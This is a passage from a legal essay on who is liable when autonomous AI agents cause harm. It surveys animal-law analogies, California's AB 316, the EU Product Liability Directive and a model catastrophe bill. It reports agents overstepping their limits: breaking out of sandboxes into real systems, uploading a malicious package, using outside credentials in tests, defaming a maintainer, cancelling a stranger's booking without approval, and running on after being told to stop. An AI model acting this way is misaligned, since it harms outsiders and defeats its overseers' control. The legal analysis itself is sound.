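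The other conditions are easier to meet. Very few companies test hacking agents this capable, so the activity is not in common usage. And unlike the harm to the mink in Washington State, the break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of harm that makes testing such agents dangerous.

The usual argument that the company can insure also has limits here. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profit groups filed against five AI companies on 12 November, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint uses the warning to show how dangerous the technology is. The warning also suggests that strict liability would work better for break-ins like the one in July, which a large company can pay for, than for the disasters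 that worry its supporters most.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of their sandbox. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They broke into real systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

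These cases are in some ways legally simpler. Someone set up the test wrongly, and a victim could sue over that mistake without any theory about AI. The agents were also doing roughly what their testers had asked, but to the wrong targets. A tester who believed the test was sealed off would not have been reckless, because she was unaware of the risk. Anthropic says the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but in law only a person or a company could be reckless.

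The models' behaviour would matter more under the keeper's rule. If a model tends to carry on attacking when there are signs that its target is real, a keeper who knows of that tendency can be strictly liable for the harm, no matter who let the model out. Since OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026, no large AI company can convincingly claim any longer that it has never heard of such behaviour.

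### When does a measured tendency count as known?

The four groups' complaint alleges that the AI companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Knowledge this general would not satisfy the Court of Appeal's test in *Ford*, just as knowing that horses can be dangerous would not. A measured rate of a particular kind of misbehaviour is much better evidence.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on an Anthropic test that measured how often its models, placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

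A keeper should plainly expect a behaviour that occurs in 39% of runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in five would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. Even 3.1% is well above the rate, less than 1%, that led one judge in *Turnbull* to doubt whether a behaviour was a characteristic. If 700 agents, the number in LASST's complaint, each faced one such scenario, on average about 22 would reach outside the sandbox at the lower rate and 273 at the higher one.

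These figures do not predict how often the models will misbehave in ordinary use. The real rate may be lower, because a weakened sandbox offers more opportunities to misbehave than a good one. It may also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The tendency was just as well known after its rate fell from 39% to 3.1%. Similarly, a dog's owner knows that it bites whether it has bitten one visitor in thirty or twelve. The lower rate matters for recklessness, because a smaller risk is easier to justify, and it may show that the developer took care. For an ultrahazardous activity, the lower rate could even count against the developer, as evidence that some danger remains after a serious effort to remove it.

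The date of the measurement also matters. Help Net Security published the figure for Mythos 5 in November, after Anthropic's incidents, and a court would need to know when Anthropic first obtained it. OpenAI created its test of how readily a model compromises systems during ExploitGym only after the attack on Hugging Face, so the evidence of what OpenAI knew in July 2026 is what its staff saw in May and June. In a later case, the evidence would also include the measured rates.

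Much of LASST's complaint comes from OpenAI's own report, and that use of the report adds to developers' incentive not to test or publish. A rule based on what a developer had reason to know, like the *Restatement*'s rule for animals, would weaken that incentive. A developer that had read about the July 2026 incident and chose not to test its next hacking agent for the same behaviour would have reason to know of the danger, even without test results of its own.

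## An agent with an anonymous operator: finding the person who is liable

Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken into its systems because OpenAI traced them and said so. Five months earlier, an AI agent had attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. The agent's operator said nothing for six days, then came forward anonymously.

### What the operator told MJ Rathbun to do

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small change to matplotlib that might make the code run faster. Willison (2026) reports that the agent was answering a request labelled suitable for beginners. Shambaugh rejected the change under a policy that required human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front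 lines of the AI revolution*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reproduces much of the operator's later statement. The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use tools and act by itself. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates the statement to mid-February and reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment".

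The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog about its work. When the agent mentioned someone's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only advice was "you should act more professional".

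OpenClaw agents also read a file that describes their personality. This agent's file called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be "an asshole". The agent was invited to rewrite the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own instructions.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence, reported in The Shamblog, is that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have given it a short instruction at the start. The operator's statement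 is hard to rely on because nobody could verify it. One sentence in it reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably because a "not" is missing.

If the operator ordered the post, the case is ordinary defamation, with the agent as the writing tool. If not, the operator still chose to let the agent publish under its own name with nobody checking, and left it running for six days after it published the attack.

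### Why strict liability would not help Shambaugh

An adapted Animals Act would be of little use to him even if he knew whom to sue. The Act's definition of damage does not mention reputation, so he would probably have a claim only if the post had made him ill. The American rules on animals and ultrahazardous activities would not help him either, because they cover only physical harm, and false statements are not a characteristic risk of keeping animals or of activities such as blasting.

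There is also a good reason not to extend them. If people had to pay for every false statement, however careful they had been, they would hesitate to publish true ones. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. Strict liability for what an agent publishes might therefore be unconstitutional, at least on matters of public concern.

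Shambaugh would have to prove fault. If a court treated him as a private person, he would need to show negligence, which seems achievable because language models are well known for inventing facts and the operator had arranged for nobody to check. If it treated him as a public figure, he would have to prove that the publisher knew the claims were false or seriously doubted them. An operator who never read the post had no doubts about it, so ignorance could protect the person who set up the agent. However, that rule exists to protect speech and is much older than AI agents.

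The operator's legal position weakened once the agent reported the reaction. American law can make a person liable for deliberately and unreasonably leaving defamatory material on property they control. It is less clear whether courts would apply this rule to a blog on someone else's servers.

### The law on strays

Abandoning an animal does not end its keeper's liability. Under section 6(3) of the Animals Act, someone who loses or gives up an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one. Under section 6(4), taking in a stray merely to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not make someone its keeper.

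A rule like the one on strays would be useful for AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares forgotten agents to space junk. Under such a rule, a user who started an agent and lost interest would stay liable for it. A hosting company that isolated the agent to stop it doing damage would not become liable for it by doing so.

But the rule does not identify the last keeper. England has required keepers to microchip their dogs since 2016, which makes it easier to find the person responsible for a stray. Rathbun had no equivalent of a microchip. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub, which hosted Rathbun's account, to disclose its records. The model providers presumably had billing records too. But getting such records takes time and money, and American courts often require evidence that a claim has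 merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

The operator is harder to find when the model is freely downloadable, because they can run it on a home computer without a provider that keeps records. On a literal reading, the company that published the model should not count as its last keeper, since the company never possessed the copy that did the harm, and the person who ran that copy became its keeper.

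A legislature could instead make the publisher liable until someone identifiable takes over. Publishers would then have a reason to record who downloads their models, but those records would miss anyone who got a copy from someone else. Publishers would also be strictly liable for agents run by thousands of strangers, which would probably end free publication. That might be justified for a model that could help someone attack a hospital, but hardly for one that might write a nasty blog post.

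It may be just to hold Rathbun's operator responsible, like a driver who flees after an accident. The difficulty is finding the operator, which is a different problem from the gap that Matthias described.

### A stranger removed from a gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a case in which the user is known. A man called Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book his gym classes. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on one waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that, as a test, it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place, and that Andrew was now third.

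Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked whether a user was authorized to book or join a waiting list for someone else, but did not check who was cancelling a booking. Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the software's supplier. Nobody appears to have told the customer who lost the place.

The story rests largely on Andrew's account and his messages, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that many people were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products. Reports also disagree about the order of events. The Next Web puts the cancellation before Andrew's request to move up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it afterwards. Axios' order better fits the account from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber security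 agency. ASD (2026) describes the cancellation as achieving what the user had requested in a way he had not explicitly approved.

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that the possible defendants include the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and even the operator of the vulnerable system. Most of them have a counterpart in the Rathbun case.

| Party | MJ Rathbun | Gym booking |
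|---|---|---|
| User | Told the agent to reply without asking, and did not read the post | Asked for classes and a better place in the queue, but did not approve the cancellation |
| Makers of the agent software | Allowed it to publish without review | Allowed it to cancel a booking without confirmation |
| Model developers | Several companies, in rotation | Anthropic, but the version is unknown |
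| Operator of the vulnerable system | None | Failed to check who was cancelling |

Both users installed and configured their own agents, so there was no separate deployer and the users also took on the deployer's share of the responsibility. The law firm Mallesons expects that Australian organisations will often be liable for what their agents do. Andrew's case is harder because, as Delaney points out, liability may depend on whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

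### Dividing liability step by step

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a method for dividing liability that starts from the log of an agent's instructions, actions and approvals. A court would look at the particular step that did the harm and ask four questions:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step?
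3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

When an agent takes an unauthorised step to achieve the user's objective, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies a result and leaves the method to the contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Liability would then fall mainly on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom, although users who knowingly granted it wide powers would share it.

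Yao compares an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it to an employee who abandons work for a private trip, which lawyers call a frolic. In that case, the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

According to Yao, the operator in the Rathbun case authorised the coding and the blogging, but the agent moved towards an aim of its own when it wrote the attack, and the lack of any review before publication was a design failure. The operator's share of the responsibility depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" is strong evidence that they knowingly granted a lot of autonomy. Their six days of inaction matter mainly to the harm the post did after they knew of it.

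In the gym case, the answers to these questions depend on the order of events. If Andrew asked to move up the queue before the agent acted, the cancellation was a means to his objective, and not a very surprising one, since moving up puts other people further back. The security researcher Florian Roth has similarly argued that Andrew asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. If the agent acted when Andrew had asked only for classes, his request is less closely connected to the cancellation, and the makers' share should be larger. A complete log with times would establish the order.

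In either version of events, the cancellation affected a stranger and the agent could not reverse it, so it should have asked Andrew first. Confirming would have taken him a few seconds. His choice of model may also matter. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading labs usually refuse to do such things. If Andrew had picked an older model to save money, his share of the responsibility might be larger.

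The supplier of the booking software should also be liable. Whoever exploited the software cannot complain that it was poorly secured, but a customer who lost a place on the list as a result can.

#### Weaknesses of the contractor comparison

A client can usually avoid liability for a contractor's wrongs partly because the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so treating it as a contractor would protect its operator without giving the victim anyone else to sue. Yao makes the developer the defendant instead. That works fairly well for a company that sells a complete agent, but less well for Rathbun, which combined free software, models from several companies and a personality file of uncertain authorship.

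The contractor comparison also favors operators who neglect their agents. An operator who reads every draft controls the agent's methods and looks like an employer, while one who sends replies of five to ten words looks like a client. Yao answers that knowingly switching an agent to autonomous mode can increase the user's share of the fault. This is sensible, but it relies on ordinary negligence, so the contractor comparison adds little.

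A worse problem with the frolic comparison is that strict product liability normally covers injury and property damage, but not a damaged reputation or a lost place in a queue. It suits another of Yao's cases, in which a companion chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to harm themselves. But if a court decided that Rathbun was on a frolic, the operator would owe nothing and Shambaugh's claim against the developers would probably fail, so the comparison would create the responsibility gap it was meant to close.

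Yao's rule on missing records is more useful. If a log is missing or incomplete, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. In the Rathbun case that was probably the operator, who ran the virtual machine, but a court would first have to find them.

### Krook's twenty outcomes

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook uses five imagined crimes to argue that there is a gap in criminal law. In each crime, an agent hires people online to do physical tasks, and Krook considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would each be liable.

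| Scenario | User | Agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | No | Depends |
| User orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Several users give instructions | Depends | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Many agents instruct each other | Depends | No | Very unlikely | Depends |

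Of the 20 outcomes, Krook counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. The nine apparently include the developer whose liability is marked "very unlikely". Krook concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap.

Each of the 20 outcomes concerns one party in one scenario, so the nine negative outcomes are not nine crimes with nobody to convict. Five of the nine concern the agent itself, which the law never convicts. Excluding the agent leaves 15 outcomes, of which one is clear, ten are conditional and four are negative.

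Even the corrected count is a poor measure of a gap, because most people connected with a crime are innocent of it. When a user orders a crime, the user is guilty, so there is no gap, yet only one of the four answers in that row is "yes". If Krook had added the company that rents out the servers to every scenario, the count would probably have included several more negative outcomes without any change in the law.

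The choice of scenarios also matters, because three of the five are built around uncertainty about who gave the instructions or what they knew. None is about a business that runs an agent with its own staff and logs, and the table has no column for a deployer. The unidentified user counts as not liable because investigators cannot establish their identity or intent, but someone who commits burglary is guilty of it even if investigators never identify them.

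The first scenario, the pyramid scheme that the user never asked for, is the strongest evidence for Krook's view. If the crime requires intent and the hired workers suspected nothing, there may be nobody to convict. But Krook is too quick to clear the user and the developer of every crime in the table, since some crimes require only recklessness. Krook also describes an Australian doctrine called Systems Intentionality, under which a company's systems and policies can show its state of mind. If British courts adopted it, several of the answers for developers might change.

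### Tying an agent to a person

After the attack, Shambaugh argued in The Shamblog for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce them. The simplest version would require an agent to show an identifier, traceable to a responsible person, before using a website. GitHub, for instance, might accept code from an agent only if the agent is registered.

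Krook objects that if the authorities punished an identifier, its user could start a new agent with a new identifier. This is a good argument against punishing agents but a weak one against using identifiers to find people, because the user is the same person no matter how many new agents they start.

Evasion is a bigger problem, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave the identifier out, and the agent can use an account that a human opened by hand. Platforms could stop much of this by checking every user's identity, but whistleblowers would then lose their anonymity too. Identifiers can also be stolen. OpenAI's agents used access keys that belonged to Hugging Face's users, and an agent that used other people's identifiers in the same way would implicate an innocent person. A court should therefore treat an identifier as evidence of who was responsible and let the person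 it identifies rebut it.

Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *How to Count AIs* (2026). As Krook describes their proposal, each action by an agent would be traceable to an identified human, and a user's agents would belong to a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. The A-corp could sign contracts and spend money, and victims could still sue it if the agents copied themselves, merged or vanished. A court could also fine it, into bankruptcy if necessary.

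An A-corp with $500 can pay only $500 in damages. If its owner is not liable for the rest, the owner can let it go bankrupt and run the same software in a new one. A legislature could protect victims by requiring insurance or minimum capital, but this would make A-corps expensive for someone who only wants an agent to book gym classes. An operator like Rathbun's, who wants to stay anonymous, might not register at all.

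In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could repay someone whose savings were spent by an agent whose operator is never found. It would help Shambaugh less, since he needed somebody to take the post down.

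## California, the European Union and a model bill: laws written for autonomous AI

Scholars are still working out how to tie an agent to a person, but legislators have started to write rules on who pays for the harm it does. Those rules are far from settled. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

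California has barred companies from using one possible defense, and the European Union has extended its rules on defective products to software. The Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, wants American states to go further and make the largest developers pay for catastrophes even if they took every reasonable precaution.

Suppose a bicycle shop with four employees rents an AI agent from a software company, which built it on a large developer's model. The shop asks the agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer records. The agent treats the backup as a duplicate and deletes it, then damages the original beyond repair. Nobody at the shop, the software company or the developer foresaw this. Rebuilding the records costs $40,000, and the shop loses another $60,000 in sales. Who has to pay for these losses?

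### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Defendants may still raise any other defence. They may present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

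The legislature was mainly guarding against a future problem. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators, *AB 316* (2025), states that no defendant had ever used this excuse successfully. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

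Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They accepted its purpose but feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. Senators added the list of preserved defences in September 2025, a month before the governor signed the bill.

That amendment was fair to defendants, but it preserved half of the argument for a responsibility gap. Matthias's first premise is that a responsible person must have had both control and knowledge. A Californian defendant can no longer argue that it lacked control because the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that it lacked knowledge because no careful company would have expected an agent to do such a thing. A good lawyer will often be able to turn the first argument into the second.

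The ban probably matters most for causation. In the Utah mink case, the farmer lost because the animals' own behaviour broke the chain of causation. AB 316 should prevent a company from arguing that its agent's choice was a similar break. A company could still blame a hacker who hijacked its agent.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The provision creates no liability, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence or find some other ground for suing. Krell therefore claimed too much when she told senators it would ensure that some legal entity answers when AI breaks the law. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban more accurately as "narrow but targeted".

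By early December 2026, there were no reports of a court applying AB 316. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) summarises the closest ruling, *Capconvert v. Brown*, from a federal court in northern California. Capconvert, a marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown for taking trade secrets. The court ordered him to stop using any AI agent built, trained or prompted with the agency's information. Brown said he had told his agent to "Stop working" and disable its scheduled jobs, but it carried on using the data in the background.

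In July 2026 the judge found that Brown had broken the order, and said that his distinction between his own actions and his agent's "rings hollow". The order had forbidden him to use such agents at all, so it was his job to make sure they stopped. He had not shown that he consulted anyone with the technical knowledge to check. The ruling shows that a court may have little patience with this excuse, but it concerned disobedience to a court order, and a person who harms a stranger is usually not under such an order.

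#### The bicycle shop in California

The shop's contract with the software company probably limits what the shop can claim, so it might sue for negligence. AB 316 lets both companies argue that nobody had foreseen an agent mistaking a backup for a duplicate, but the argument is weak. Replit's coding assistant had already deleted a production database, so the destruction of data is a foreseeable kind of accident even if this particular mistake was new. If the software company let the agent delete whole files without asking for confirmation, a jury could easily find the company careless.

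If instead the company did require confirmation, but the agent got around it in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, then nobody was negligent and the shop bears the loss. The shop may also bear the loss if the court regards the damage as purely financial, because American courts seldom allow negligence claims for such losses.

If the shop wins, the companies may argue that it should have kept a second backup where the agent could not reach it. If a jury found the shop 30% at fault, it would reduce the shop's $100,000 to $70,000. AB 316 also binds the shop. If a customer sues because the shop lost the record of a paid order, the shop cannot blame the agent either.

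### How the EU treats software that keeps learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a directive from 1985. But if an update or continued learning substantially modifies a product, the new directive treats it as placed on the market again on the date of the modification. The new rules may therefore soon cover many agents that are already on sale.

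A directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, and victims normally cannot sue a private company until their own country has passed such a law. Some countries are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. If the model inside the agent is defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the agent's manufacturer or the model's. Neither can avoid this liability through its terms of service. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, but a company that builds such software into its own product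 is liable for the software's defects.

The victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A manufacturer's liability is therefore narrower than that of a tiger's keeper, who is liable for any harm the tiger does.

Randomness makes it harder to identify the defect. A glass bottle that explodes differs in some way from the others in its batch, but an agent that wrongly deletes a file may be identical to 10,000 copies that did the same job properly. The victim must therefore either argue that the design they all share is defective or rely on the failure itself. The manufacturer will say that everybody knows agents make mistakes. That defence is weak if the mistake was serious, because the directive's preamble says that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

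The directive's rules on learning come close to answering Matthias directly. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" for the resulting harm. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the defect arose only after release, but not if the cause was software it still controlled. It has that control for as long as it can send updates.

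Matthias's imagined AIBO, which learns to gallop and runs into a child, is an easy case under these rules. Parents are entitled to expect that a toy will not learn to run into children. Sony would probably have to compensate the child even though none of its engineers had foreseen the galloping.

#### Presumptions that help the victim

Victims often cannot see how a product works, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

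1. the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
2. the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a legal requirement to keep logs; or
3. the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively hard despite disclosure, the court must presume a defect, or its causal role, once the victim shows that it is likely, so someone harmed by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works internally.

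Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions. But the rules make opacity much less useful to them, because a company that says it can't explain what its agent did will have trouble proving that the agent was not defective.

### Defects that science could not have discovered

Manufacturers may still be able to use unpredictability as an excuse through the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the manufacturer knew, so a company gains nothing by not testing its agent.

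The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have predicted the accident. If the agent destroys a backup once in 10,000 runs, the defect is discoverable, because 50,000 test runs would almost certainly reveal it. If it does so once in 100 million runs, the same test has only about a 0.05% chance of showing a failure. The defence is then more plausible, but researchers have begun to forecast rare failures from smaller tests, so even a very rare defect may be discoverable.

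Much will depend on how a court describes the defect, as it did in the English cases about rearing horses. A manufacturer will prefer a narrow description, such as "confuses backups with duplicates when file names follow a certain pattern", which perhaps no scientist could have found. A victim will say that the defect was an agent able to delete data irreversibly without a reliable check, which any competent engineer could have found. The preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour supports the victim, because it would mean very little if a manufacturer could escape liability merely because the behaviour was new.

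The date also matters, because the directive refers to knowledge when the product entered the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it. Manufacturers may argue that they need to satisfy only one of these. The preamble does not settle the question, since one passage repeats both times and another mentions only the period of control. The second passage suggests that a company must keep up with research for as long as it can update its agent. On that reading, the company could be liable for a defect that was undiscoverable at release but became discoverable while it could still update the agent.

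Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence. They may also exclude it for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. A country could therefore decide that the makers of AI agents, rather than the people the agents harm, should bear the risk of defects that could not have been discovered.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The bicycle shop gets nothing under the directive, whether or not the agent was defective. Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't claim for its own losses. A shopkeeper who trades in her own name also gets nothing, because the directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately.

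If the same agent had deleted the only copies of a family's photographs, the family could have claimed the cost of restoring them. If it had deleted a clinic's records, and a patient had then been given a drug she was allergic to, she could have claimed for her injury. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes. It does not cover pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves.

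The directive does not cover financial losses, which is a large omission for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive will not change this because it covers harm to people.

#### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The shop can still sue under its country's ordinary law of contract or negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. Both companies and individuals could have used it to claim for any kind of loss that their national law compensates.

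The proposal kept the requirement of fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if a defendant refused. If a victim proved the defendant's fault, courts could in many cases have presumed that the fault led to what the AI did. For other systems, such as an agent that tidies a shop's records, courts could have presumed this link only if it was excessively difficult to prove. That presumption might have helped the shop against a careless software company, but not if everyone had been careful.

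The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

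This reply doesn't answer the complaint. The AI Act lets regulators demand information from companies and fine them, which may prevent some accidents, but fines don't restore a victim's lost customer records. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak also wants liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap here, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI could use this defence for the research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

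### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the month of the break-in at Hugging Face, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a draft that any American state could adopt. It would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to apply the common-law test. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful.

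The developer would be strictly liable if its models caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people, in one event or over 12 months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state; or
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months.

The bill applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and have a general-purpose model capable of causing such harm. If several developers contributed to one model, for example if one trained it and another improved it, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them.

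A developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or that it had intentions of its own. This goes further than California's ban because, under strict liability, the developer is liable even if a careful company would not have foreseen the harm. The developer could still deny that its model caused the harm, that the model's contribution was closely enough connected to the harm to count, or that the total harm reached a threshold.

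Foreseeability matters again for models that anyone can download, whose developers would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. Such a developer might therefore escape liability if its model did something unprecedented, although another clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

Deployers and users are exempt only from this new liability, so a victim could still sue them for negligence. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost of the new liability on to deployers or users.

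#### Objections to the bill

The bill does not require anyone to buy insurance, hold a minimum amount of capital or pay into a common fund. It also finds that no victim or deployer could insure against harm on this scale. That is a reason to place the cost elsewhere, but the developer may be unable to pay it either, and Ramakrishnan's figures show that a company has little reason to take care when the damage would exceed its assets. An insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear operators would improve the bill.

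The bill's death threshold is also odd. If a developer's models cause 99 deaths in a year, the victims' families get nothing under the bill, but one more death makes the developer strictly liable for all 100. Those deaths need not come from what most people would call a catastrophe. A developer with 500 million users would reach the threshold with one death a year for every five million users. Several lawsuits already allege that ChatGPT contributed to people's deaths. If courts agreed often enough, the bill would become a general rule of strict liability for chatbots, and Ramakrishnan's worry about overcautious medical answers would apply.

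Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might also fail to work, restrict open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for any harm its customers cause with its model may prefer to run the hospital software or the trading service itself, where it can control the risks. Large developers would then become larger, though perhaps also safer.

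Ramakrishnan objects to relying on liability alone, under any standard. Society depends on developers to discover and understand the dangers of their models, and he argues that suing them afterwards can create partly perverse incentives. He wants the government or independent experts to check that developers are investigating the risks properly. This is a strong argument for regulation, but it does not count much against the bill. A developer may fear that its test results will become evidence against it in a negligence case, but under strict liability it pays regardless of what it knew, so it has less reason to remain ignorant.

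An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would move the law in the opposite direction by limiting developers' liability for similarly large disasters. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the protection would apply only if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A developer that met these conditions but was merely careless could escape liability for a hundred deaths. Many victims would then go without compensation, but only because legislators had chosen that result.

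### Who pays for the deleted records

The bicycle shop is as badly off under the model bill as under the EU directive, because its $100,000 loss is far below $1 billion. The result changes if the same fault affects many customers at once, which can easily happen when they all use one model. If 30,000 shops each spend $40,000 rebuilding their records, the damage comes to $1.2 billion. The table shows who would pay under each of these laws, leaving aside contracts and other national or state law.

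| What the agent deletes | California, with AB 316 | EU directive | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shop's customer records | The software company or the developer, if it was careless and the court accepts this type of loss | Nobody | Nobody |
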